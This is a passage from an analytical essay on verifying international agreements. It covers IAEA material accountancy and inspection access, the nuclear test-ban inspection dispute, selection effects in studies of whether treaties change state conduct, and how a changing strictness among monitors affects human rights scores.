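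How soon inspectors must detect a diversion depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. To raise the alarm in time, inspectors must therefore check separated plutonium far more often than fresh reactor fuel.

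Material accountancy is the method for checking whether a significant quantity has gone missing. The operator adds what came into a plant to the opening stock, subtracts what went out and what remains, and reports the difference as "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the difference is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency then checks whether measurement error could explain the difference.

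Suppose a plant's plutonium balance has a standard error of 5 kg. If the agency investigates any shortfall above 10 kg, an honest operator will face an investigation about 2 percent of the time, and a state that steals 8 kg will face one about 34 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 15 kg would nearly eliminate false alarms but cut the chance of detecting the theft to 8 percent. If better instruments reduced the standard error to 1 kg, the agency could lower the threshold to 2 kg and almost certainly detect the theft, while still investigating an honest operator only about 2 percent of the time.

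A state can hide a theft within the measurement error without falsifying its records. If the error is too small for that, the state has to overstate what is in its containers, and inspectors can expose this by measuring a sample of them. Accountancy and sampling can therefore each detect thefts that the other misses, but neither works well where measurements are poor or the plant is very large.

### Confirming a declaration and ruling out secret activity

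The checks described so far test whether a state's declaration is correct, not whether it is complete. Until the early 1990s the agency concentrated on declared plants. It changed its approach after the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some states that had accepted full inspections, including Iraq. Since 1997 states have been able to sign an additional protocol that gives the agency more information and wider access.

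For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. The agency calls this the "broader conclusion" and first drew it in 1999. According to the IAEA glossary, the agency bases this conclusion on having found "no indications" of diverted material, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The glossary also states that absolute assurance is not possible.

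As in the Bayesian example, the value of "no indications" depends on how likely the agency would have been to find indications of a secret programme if one existed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other governments. Suppose that this wider search would expose a secret programme 30 percent of the time. If it found nothing, the chance of violation that remains after endless clean inspections of declared sites would fall from 11.1 percent to 8 percent. This improvement is modest, and the 30 percent is an assumption. Nobody can measure the real rate the way inspectors test a scale against a known weight, because there is no known set of secret programmes on which to test the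 search.

The scope of an agreement also limits what a clean result can mean. For 2024 the agency concluded that the nuclear material and facilities it safeguarded in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agreements with these three countries cover only listed items, so the conclusion can be accurate even though India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to have them.

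### Access that reassures a rival and exposes secrets

Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding undeclared activity if governments let them go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments refuse because the access that would reassure a rival also exposes military secrets.

Their model has two states. One is tempted to arm in secret, and the other can monitor it and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. A deal not to arm holds only if cheating does not pay:

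$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\;\ge\;\delta\lambda G-k$$

The right side is the temptation to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds within one period with probability λ, and success improves the state's position by *G* compared with being punished. The left side is what the state risks. *S* is the most that the other side can offer for compliance. The cheater loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and monitoring reveals it, which happens with probability τ. As in the tariff game, δ is the weight on the next period. The stronger the temptation, the higher τ has to be, which sets a minimum level of access.

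There is also a maximum amount of access that an agreement can allow, because inspectors may learn where a country's weaknesses are. Beyond that maximum, the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or by arming to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because enough access would expose cheating at once. On this account, fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare.

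The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a few would not change the results, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because even an honest state might face punishment.

Iraq's conduct between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of 2003 suggests that a state may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed involved sites connected with Saddam Hussein's own safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Officials discuss the danger in captured recordings of his meetings. American leaders took the obstruction as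 a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the threat to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. This goes too far, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Permanent inspections would have prevented that, so even a ruler with no fear of a coup would have had a reason to refuse them. They also cite the American-led survey of Iraq after the invasion as proof that inspections could have been thorough enough, but that survey worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen.

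British records from between the world wars fit the argument better. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled, and a year later its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". These were internal papers, so the fear of exposure was probably real. Britain resisted inspections, France would not limit armies or air forces without them, and the powers reached no agreement on either. They did limit large warships, which take years to build in open shipyards where spies can count them. Spies were less good at judging a ship's weight, as the oversized cruisers *Atago* and *Gorizia* showed. But the Admiralty had expected to miss small excesses and thought them unimportant.

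In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the risk that inspections would expose military secrets. American negotiators of the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most secret plants. They later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

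By then the sensor had changed, but Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals' objections to inspection protected incompetence more than military strength. The case therefore cannot show how much technology mattered and how much politics did. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises her 2026 book as arguing that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

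Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how often the fear of exposure prevented a deal. They chose their cases for variety, so that frequency remains unknown.

### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unidentified tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history of the Kennedy years.

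According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960 and the United States proposed 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961. Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. He thought he was accepting an offer of two to four inspections that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had made that autumn in conversations with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, but the Americans denied having made one.

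Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained how he arrived at his numbers for inspections. The Americans had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists expected at most 60 such events a year and American scientists up to 100, which gave 12 to 20 inspections a year. Better instruments allowed him to lower that to eight or ten.

The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose a state hides five tests among 60 unidentified events, and inspectors choose events at random and recognise every test they visit. Three inspections would then find at least one test 23 percent of the time, seven would do so 47 percent of the time, and 12 would do so 69 percent of the time. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious events first, which would improve their chances, but they might fail to find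 traces of an explosion deep underground.

Dean also told Kuznetsov that an allowance of two or three inspections would amount to one, because the United States could never risk having none left, and using one would start a long argument about whether it could use the others.

By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a commentary on verifying limits on AI, argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. This seems right about the final positions. The earlier American figures did start from seismology, but seismology could not establish that one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events was the correct ratio.

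The dispute looks like a case of Coe and Vaynman's problem, since the Soviets would accept at most three inspections and the Americans wanted at least seven. But a compromise at five might not have produced a treaty. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections, even the two or three he had accepted earlier. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left out underground tests, which were the ones that had required inspectors. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and that month American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

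## Comparing states that joined with states that did not

Inspectors can sometimes establish that a state is keeping an agreement, but they cannot tell whether the agreement is the reason. To estimate how much a treaty changes conduct, political scientists study many states at once, usually comparing parties with non-parties or the same states before and after joining. They then try to remove the effect of screening, in which the states that join are those already inclined to comply.

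### The selection problem

Ideally a researcher would observe each state's conduct over the same years both as a party to the treaty and as a non-party. Statisticians call these the state's potential outcomes. Only one of them happens, so the researcher has to estimate the other from different states or different years.

Let *Y*(1) be how often a state violates a rule if it joins the treaty, and *Y*(0) how often it does so if it stays out. With *J* for the average over states that joined and *N* for the average over those that did not, the difference that a researcher can observe is

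$$\bar Y_J(1)-\bar Y_N(0)=\left[\bar Y_J(1)-\bar Y_J(0)\right]+\left[\bar Y_J(0)-\bar Y_N(0)\right]$$

The difference in conduct between states that joined a treaty and states that did not has two parts. The first is the treaty's effect on the states that joined. The second is the difference that would have existed between the two groups without any treaty, which is due to screening. The data alone cannot show how large each part is.

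Suppose that, without a treaty, 50 willing states would each violate a rule in 20 percent of years, and 50 reluctant states would each violate it in 60 percent. Joining lowers each group's rate by 5 percentage points. Forty willing states and ten reluctant states join.

| | Violation rate, parties | Violation rate, non-parties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing states | 15% (40 states) | 20% (10 states) | 5 points |
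| Reluctant states | 55% (10 states) | 60% (40 states) | 5 points |
| All states | 23% | 52% | 29 points |

Parties violate the rule 29 percentage points less often than non-parties, but the treaty accounts for only 5 of those points. A researcher who knew which states were willing could find the treaty's effect by comparing parties with equally willing non-parties. Willingness is hard to measure, so most methods in this field are attempts to approximate it or work around it.

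Screening can also favor states that are more likely to violate, as it did among the dictatorships that joined the torture convention. If ten willing and forty reluctant states had joined, parties would violate the rule in 47 percent of years and non-parties in 28 percent. A treaty that reduced violations would then appear to have increased them by 19 percentage points.

Comparing the same states before and after they join avoids some of this. In the first example, the joiners' rate falls from 28 to 23 percent, and that 5-point drop is the true effect. If violations were also falling by 10 points everywhere for some other reason, the joiners' rate would fall by 15 points, and the researcher could subtract the 10-point drop among non-joiners to recover the 5-point effect. The comparison fails when governments join just as they are about to change anyway. A newly elected government might ratify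 the treaty in its first year and reform the police in its second, and the reform would look like an effect of the treaty.

Medical researchers avoid these problems by assigning treatments at random. Nobody can do that with treaty membership, and *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* calls this perhaps the hardest obstacle in the field.

### The dispute over Article VIII

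The best-known argument about screening concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments on their current account, such as payments for imports. Members can put off accepting it, so at any time only some of them are bound by it.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared the two groups using data through 1997, including 100 cases of a country accepting Article VIII. After controlling for the obvious reasons a government might restrict payments, such as economic trouble, she found that accepting the obligation made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The 27-point figure is for a country in the second year after its last restriction, when a relapse is a serious possibility.

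Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that control variables remove only the screening that researchers can measure. A government determined to open its economy might both accept Article VIII and leave payments unrestricted, but the data did not measure that determination. Von Stein adapted James Heckman's method of estimating two equations together, one for whether a country signs and one for how it behaves. If countries that sign unexpectedly, given their measured traits, also behave better than expected, the method attributes some of their good conduct to unmeasured factors that also led them to sign. She estimated the treaty's effect at about 13 points and concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

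*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) first objected that von Stein's title, "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?", presents the two as alternatives. A treaty can do both. A government may join because it means to comply, then face an unforeseen crisis and still not impose the restrictions it promised to avoid, because breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Evidence that a treaty screens is therefore not evidence against its constraining effect.

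Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objection was that von Stein had changed several things at once and credited the whole difference to screening. She used a different curve to turn country traits into probabilities (a probit model where Simmons had used a logit) and controlled differently for the time since a country's last restriction. She also calculated the effect for a typical non-signatory, and the effect was about 4 points larger for a typical signatory. Simmons and Hopkins re-ran the models, changing one choice at a time.

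| Model | Reduction in the chance of restrictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's logit model, re-estimated | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
| The same with a probit model | 22 points | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's control for time | 12.4 points | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model, assuming no unmeasured screening | 16.4 points | 2.6 to 30.8 |
| Von Stein's model, allowing for it | 12.9 points | −3.5 to 28.5 |

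All the rows are for a country one year past its last restriction. Allowing for unmeasured screening lowers the estimate by 3.5 points, roughly a quarter of the gap between the two original results. Changing the control for time has a much larger effect. This supports Simmons and Hopkins against von Stein, but it is also a problem for the original finding, because a defensible change to one control variable cut that finding in half. Simmons and Hopkins reply that even the smallest estimate is substantial, since a country that had recently imposed restrictions would have a 24 percent probability of restricting again as a non-signatory and an 11 percent probability as a signatory.

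They also argued that von Stein's calculation was unsound because it included a variable marking the years after a country had signed. That variable perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory, so the best-fitting estimates do not exist. Her model's estimated probability of signing was above 99.9999 percent for 1,232 observations.

For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They divided the data into six-year windows. In 66 of these, a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year, and another 1,634 windows could serve as comparisons. Most of those were poor matches, because the countries in them had an average estimated chance of signing of 2 percent, compared with 43 percent for the signatories. They therefore required both countries in a pair to have restricted payments equally often in the first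 four years of the window and to have had a similar chance of signing. To capture political will, they included membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital, reasoning that a government determined to liberalise would do so elsewhere too.

They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, which is close to Simmons's first figure. However, the confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's 27. Matching therefore supports the claim that Article VIII had some effect but leaves the size of that effect uncertain. The signatories excluded for lack of a match also tended to be those most likely to sign. In one of the matched sets, the remaining signatories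 had an average 33 percent chance of signing. The result is therefore least informative about the countries for which screening was probably strongest.

Two disagreements remained after the exchange. The first is about unmeasured causes. Matching assumes that no unmeasured cause affects both joining and conduct, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge, but von Stein argued that such causes exist. Simmons and Hopkins suggest using knowledge of the countries in the matched pairs to look for what the missing cause might be. The second disagreement is about timing. Von Stein showed that countries began to change their behaviour about four years before signing, which she took as a sign of screening. Simmons and Hopkins replied that a government planning to sign has reason to prepare, so some of the early change is an effect of the treaty. The early change was also smaller in their own matched sample,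 where the share of signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent over the four years before signing. Both explanations predict improvement before signing, so the statistics cannot distinguish between them, though records of why a finance ministry lifted its controls might.

### Ratifying human rights treaties

Article VIII was a favourable case for finding an effect. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) notes that information about compliance with it is readily available, and cites Simmons's argument that states comply with monetary law because violations could deter international business. By contrast, a government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little reason to retaliate.

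Hathaway assembled data on 166 nations over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better ratings than countries that had not, although many ratifying countries were violating their obligations. But after she accounted for economic development, war, democracy and other influences, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices across all countries, though ratification was associated with better practices among full democracies.

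Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty both creates a legal obligation and announces a position, and that governments can earn credit for the announcement. Where monitoring is weak, a government may ratify to relieve pressure for reforms it would find harder to make. She doesn't claim to have proved that treaties make conduct worse. Countries with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. The first possibility is the kind of selection that produced the 19-point illusion in the example above. This possibility deserves considerable weight because it describes Vreeland's multiparty dictatorships, which a general democracy score would only partly distinguish from other dictatorships.

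Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, accept that governments often ratify as window dressing, and that this sometimes makes their practices worse. They also find a benefit, and call the combination a paradox of empty promises. The spread of human rights treaties gave the cause a legitimacy that private organisations could use against any government, whether or not it had ratified, and states with stronger links to those organisations treated their people better. If the treaties work through activists in this way, comparing parties with non-parties would miss much of the benefit. But the evidence for the benefit has its own selection problem, because international organisations recruit members more easily in countries whose governments already tolerate them. Some of the better treatment may therefore have come before the links.

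In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu tried to measure states' willingness to join treaties, which earlier studies had left out. He estimated each state's preferences from its record of joining treaties, much as scholars of the American Congress estimate legislators' positions from their votes. He could then compare a party to a human rights treaty with a non-party whose record suggested it was similarly willing to join such treaties. He found that the convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but he found no effect for the torture convention or for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedoms such as speech and fair trial.

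This goes further than adding control variables, and a general enthusiasm for treaties could not easily explain a result that appears for one convention but not for two others. But a ratification record shows how willing a state is to sign, not why. A dictatorship that ratifies to placate its opponents could have a similar record to a democracy that ratifies because it agrees with the text. Monitors may also have judged abuses more strictly over time, which would hide real improvement and could partly explain the two null results.

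An average over all countries can also hide an effect that occurs in only a few, such as those that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where Simmons expects treaties to work best. If a treaty cut abuses by 10 points in one fifth of its members and did nothing in the others, the average effect would be 2 points, which is probably too small to detect with crude scores of torture or repression.

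Scholars have not agreed on any of this. K4D's *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* (2021), an evidence review for policymakers, found that the large statistical studies broadly showed little or no effect, and sometimes a decline, but that their methods were controversial enough to undermine confidence in the results. Case studies of how activists use the treaties in their own countries were more positive but less systematic.

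### Pooling the studies

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led a ten-year project to combine the statistical evidence on treaties of every kind. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of agreements among more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which merges the results of separate studies. They covered 53 treaties.

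The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including a rise in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with a fall in child labour, though it was not written for that purpose.

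The review also found that, outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms.

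This is only weak evidence for the view of Downs and colleagues that serious commitments need enforcement. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The finding that enforcement helps outside trade and finance therefore comes from two environmental treaties, and it could be due to anything else that distinguished those two. The sample contains no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism, so it cannot show whether one would work. States also choose whether to put enforcement into a treaty, and they may accept it mainly when they intend to comply. Two cases are little basis for Poirier and Hoffman's advice that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

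The 53 treaties are fewer than 2 percent of the multilateral treaties in effect, and they are not a random sample, because researchers study treaties for which data exist and which some states did not join. The Convention on the Rights of the Child barely meets the second condition, because every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified it. Studies of its effects have to rely heavily on the few years in which some states had joined and others had not, which makes the finding of harm hard to trust.

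Pooling the studies raises another problem because they measured very different things. The review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists economic growth, health and trade flows among the outcomes. To put the results on one scale, the researchers converted each into a z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. But a z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. The same effect measured on four times as many independent observations gives a z-statistic twice as large. Customs offices record trade in detail every year for thousands of pairs of countries, while torture scores depend on what monitors can learn and record. Trade treaties could therefore look more successful partly because their results are easier to measure.

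Even for trade, individual studies disagree. The first statistical study of whether World Trade Organization membership increases trade found no significant effect, and later studies have pointed in both directions. A meta-analysis also doesn't remove a bias that its studies share, so if most of the 82 studies failed to deal fully with screening, their average is affected too.

One result of the review bears directly on the argument about Article VIII. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He and his colleagues infer that treaties work mainly by influencing governments during the negotiations, and less through the legal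 obligations that follow. That may be right, and the pattern would fit Simmons and Hopkins's claim that governments change in anticipation. It would also fit von Stein's view, because governments that were already changing course would show most of their improvement around the time they signed.

All these comparisons also face the problem Simmons raised, that states outside a treaty may adopt its norms. In the numerical example, if a treaty lowered violations by 5 points everywhere, a comparison of similar parties and non-parties would show no effect, even though the treaty had worked better than one that influenced only its members. Hathaway accepts that human rights treaties may have had such a general effect. Comparisons of trade agreements can instead overstate the effect. When members buy from one another instead of from outsiders, members' trade rises and non-members' trade falls, so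 the gap between them is larger than what the agreement added to total trade.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the whole world before and after a treaty, rather than parties with non-parties. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compares global cigarette consumption after governments adopted the convention with the level projected from the earlier trend. This approach includes any effect on countries that never joined. But it has no untreated group, so a worldwide change in incomes or cigarette prices at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the convention.

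## Scoring conduct from written reports

Nobody has a count of the prisoners a government tortures, so Hathaway, Vreeland and most others who study human rights treaties have used scores instead. A monitor, usually the US State Department or Amnesty International, writes a yearly report on each country. Academic coders use fixed rules to turn the report into a score. Other researchers then treat the score as a measure of what the government did.

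The Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) project scores torture, extrajudicial killing, disappearances and political imprisonment separately, from 0 for frequent abuse to 2 for none. The Political Terror Scale has one score for Amnesty's reports and another for the State Department's, each from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) thinks the coders apply their rules reliably, so the scores are a fair record of what the reports contain. But the reports contain only what monitors found out and decided to include. Among the creators of the datasets he used, only Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore say openly that their torture scale measures reports of torture and not torture itself.

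By these scores, average respect for human rights hardly changed between the late 1970s and 2010, although elections spread to many more countries and monitoring improved.

### How better monitoring can hide an improvement

The political scientists Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink suspected that better monitoring was part of the explanation. As monitors learn more about abuses, a country can seem to get worse when only the information about it has changed. This is called an information effect.

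Suppose a country's police torture 200 people in one year and 120 in the next. In the first year, monitors learn of 40 cases, a fifth of the total. Then a local human rights group opens an office near the main prison, and in the second year monitors learn of 60, or half. If coders record "frequent" torture whenever a report describes 50 cases or more, they will record it only in the second year, even though the police tortured fewer people that year.

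| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People tortured | 200 | 120 |
| Share of cases monitors learn about | 20% | 50% |
| Cases in the report | 40 | 60 |
| Score | 1 (some torture) | 0 (frequent torture) |

Torture fell by 40 percent, but the score got worse. If the country had ratified a treaty between the two years, a researcher might conclude that the treaty had done harm.

Fariss uses the term "standard of accountability" for how strict monitors are at a given time. He argues that the standard rose because monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. Amnesty International began with political prisoners and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had frequently made opponents disappear in the 1960s. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman and degrading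 treatment might count as torture in future.

The State Department's reports on Guatemala also grew longer. The section on torture had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's coders recorded frequent torture in 1981, some torture in 1991 and frequent torture again in 2001. Guatemala's civil war was near its worst in 1981 and ended in 1996, so it is hard to believe that torture was as common in 2001 as in 1981. The word counts don't show how common torture actually was, though. It may have been frequent in all three years, and monitors may have missed much of it in 1991.

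Machine analysis of the reports suggests the same. Park, Greene and Colaresi asked whether new communication technology had changed the content of human rights reports. According to Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?*, they found that the categories of rights in the reports had become deeper and more complicated as information increased. A later report might, for example, include more detail about working conditions even if those conditions had not worsened.

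### A model in which the standard can move

Fariss used a latent variable model to separate conduct from strictness. Such a model uses several imperfect indicators to estimate something nobody can observe. Examiners use similar models to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Fariss estimated each country's true respect for what he calls physical integrity rights, meaning freedom from torture, political imprisonment, disappearance and killing by the state.

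Eight of his thirteen indicators were scores coded from the yearly reports. The other five were yes-or-no records of extreme events, such as genocides, political executions and government killings of more than 25 civilians. Scholars update these event records as historians and truth commissions find out about more massacres, but nobody goes back to revise the State Department's 1981 report on Guatemala.

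Let θ stand for the true respect for rights in country *i* in year *t*. The model assumes that it is usually close to its value the year before. The probability that indicator *j* puts the country in category *k* is

$$P(y_{itj}=k)=F(\alpha_{tjk}-\beta_j\theta_{it})-F(\alpha_{tj,k-1}-\beta_j\theta_{it})$$

*F* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The slope β measures how sharply an indicator separates good records from bad ones. The thresholds α mark the boundaries between categories, and for the worst category the second term is zero. The subscript *t* shows that the thresholds for the report-based scores can differ from year to year. Fariss dropped it for the event records, whose thresholds are fixed, so a massacre counts the same in 1955 as in 2005.

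Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and the threshold between frequent torture and some torture is 0. A country with θ = 0 then has a 50 percent chance of the worst score. Twenty years later, its θ has risen to 1, but the threshold has risen to 1.5, so its chance of the worst score is *F*(0.5), or 62 percent. A researcher who believed the threshold was still 0 would infer that θ had fallen to −0.5.

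Fariss estimated the model for 1949 to 2010 twice, once with fixed thresholds for every indicator and once with moving thresholds for the report-based scores. Average respect for rights was roughly flat in the later decades with fixed thresholds, but with moving thresholds it fell until the late 1970s and then rose. The version with moving thresholds also fitted the data much better. Its score was better by about 1,300 points on a measure that penalises complicated models, and a difference of 10 is normally enough to prefer one model to another.

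The threshold for political imprisonment stayed the same while others moved, as his theory would predict, because Amnesty had been documenting political prisoners from the beginning.

### The torture convention again

Fariss then used both sets of estimates to test the earlier finding that ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with worse human rights records. He controlled for democracy, income, population and the previous year's level of respect for rights. Ratification was again associated with less respect in the estimates that used the fixed standard, but with more respect in those that used the moving standard.

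The sign can flip because ratification and monitors' strictness both increased over time. Few countries had joined the convention in the late 1980s and most had by 2010, so countries' years of membership fall disproportionately in the period when monitors were strictest. Comparing countries only within the same year should remove much of this bias, since the reports on a given year are written to roughly the same standard.

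The two coefficients clearly differ (*p* < 0.004). The evidence that the new one is above zero is much weaker (*p* < 0.098) and does not meet the usual 5 percent threshold. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, later extended the result to other human rights treaties and reported that it held under various measures and specifications.

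None of this establishes that the convention reduced torture. Fariss accepts that changing the outcome measure does not address screening. He also argues that his result undermines a key assumption of Vreeland and of Hollyer and Rosendorff, who set out to explain why states that torture join the convention. That conclusion seems premature, because they compared dictatorships with one another. The worst dictatorships could have been the keenest to sign even if members as a whole had better records than non-members.

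### What the dispute depends on

CIRI co-founder David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) objected in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that the improving trend came from the model's assumptions. They replaced every indicator of lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical upward trend. When they relaxed the assumptions so that all indicators could have a similar effect on the result, the improvement disappeared. In their view, the model gives heavy weight to rare mass killings and discounts far more common abuses.

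Fariss denied this in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*. He argued that the weights in such a model are the slopes, and that each indicator has about the same weight whether or not the standard can change. The model treats only the thresholds of the report-based scores differently.

Fariss is right about the slopes, but Cingranelli and Filippov are right about the source of the trend. Suppose every country's θ rises by one unit in a given year, and each report-based threshold rises by β. Every report-based score then has the same probability as before. Those scores can still help rank countries within a year, but they can't distinguish better conduct under stricter monitors from unchanged conduct under unchanged monitors. Only indicators with fixed thresholds can do that, and in the 2014 model these were the records of mass killing and executions. Fariss himself notes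 that comparisons over time would be impossible if every threshold could move.

The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that massacres and everyday abuse reflect one underlying trait. If they do, a fall in mass killing alongside flat torture scores means that monitors became stricter about torture. But governments might have committed fewer massacres after the Cold War and gone on torturing suspects at the same rate. The flat scores would then be accurate, and the apparent change in the monitors would be due to a real difference between the two kinds of abuse. The better fit doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model with one trait and fixed thresholds would fit badly under either.

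There is some evidence for the single trait. Earlier work by Fariss and Keith Schnakenberg found that the abuses CIRI records tend to occur together in a given year, but the dispute is about change over decades. CIRI's political imprisonment score is perhaps better evidence. There was an independent reason for its standard to stay stable, and Fariss reports that the raw score improved between 1981 and 2011, so the improvement was not confined to massacres. Even so, the collapse of communist governments could have emptied political prisons without changing how police treat ordinary suspects.

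Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, investigated where bias enters the scores. They used machine learning on the text of the reports and found substantial evidence of bias in the scores. An experiment on coders then found no sign that the coders were responsible, which left the monitoring and writing of the reports as the remaining possible source. Haschke helps produce the Political Terror Scale, so he has some stake in its coders' reputation, but the finding also reflects poorly on the scores. It supports the claim that the standard changed, but it doesn't establish how much the standard changed or whether torture fell.

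Settling those questions would require a different kind of data. One option is a record of torture made by the same method over a long period, such as medical examinations of released prisoners or surveys that ask people of different ages what happened to them in custody. Another is for monitors to reassess old case files by current standards. Either could be done in a few countries with good archives, but probably not in 150. The problem may be smaller for recent years. In the later version of the model, the thresholds for the scores based on State Department reports stop changing in about 2002, so those scores should be more comparable from then until the data end in 2015.

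### What states report about themselves

Human rights treaties also require governments to report on their own conduct. Each member of the torture convention must send the Committee against Torture a first report within a year of joining and another every four years. Many reports are late, and in the late 2010s fewer than one state in five was up to date with all its reports under the United Nations human rights treaties.

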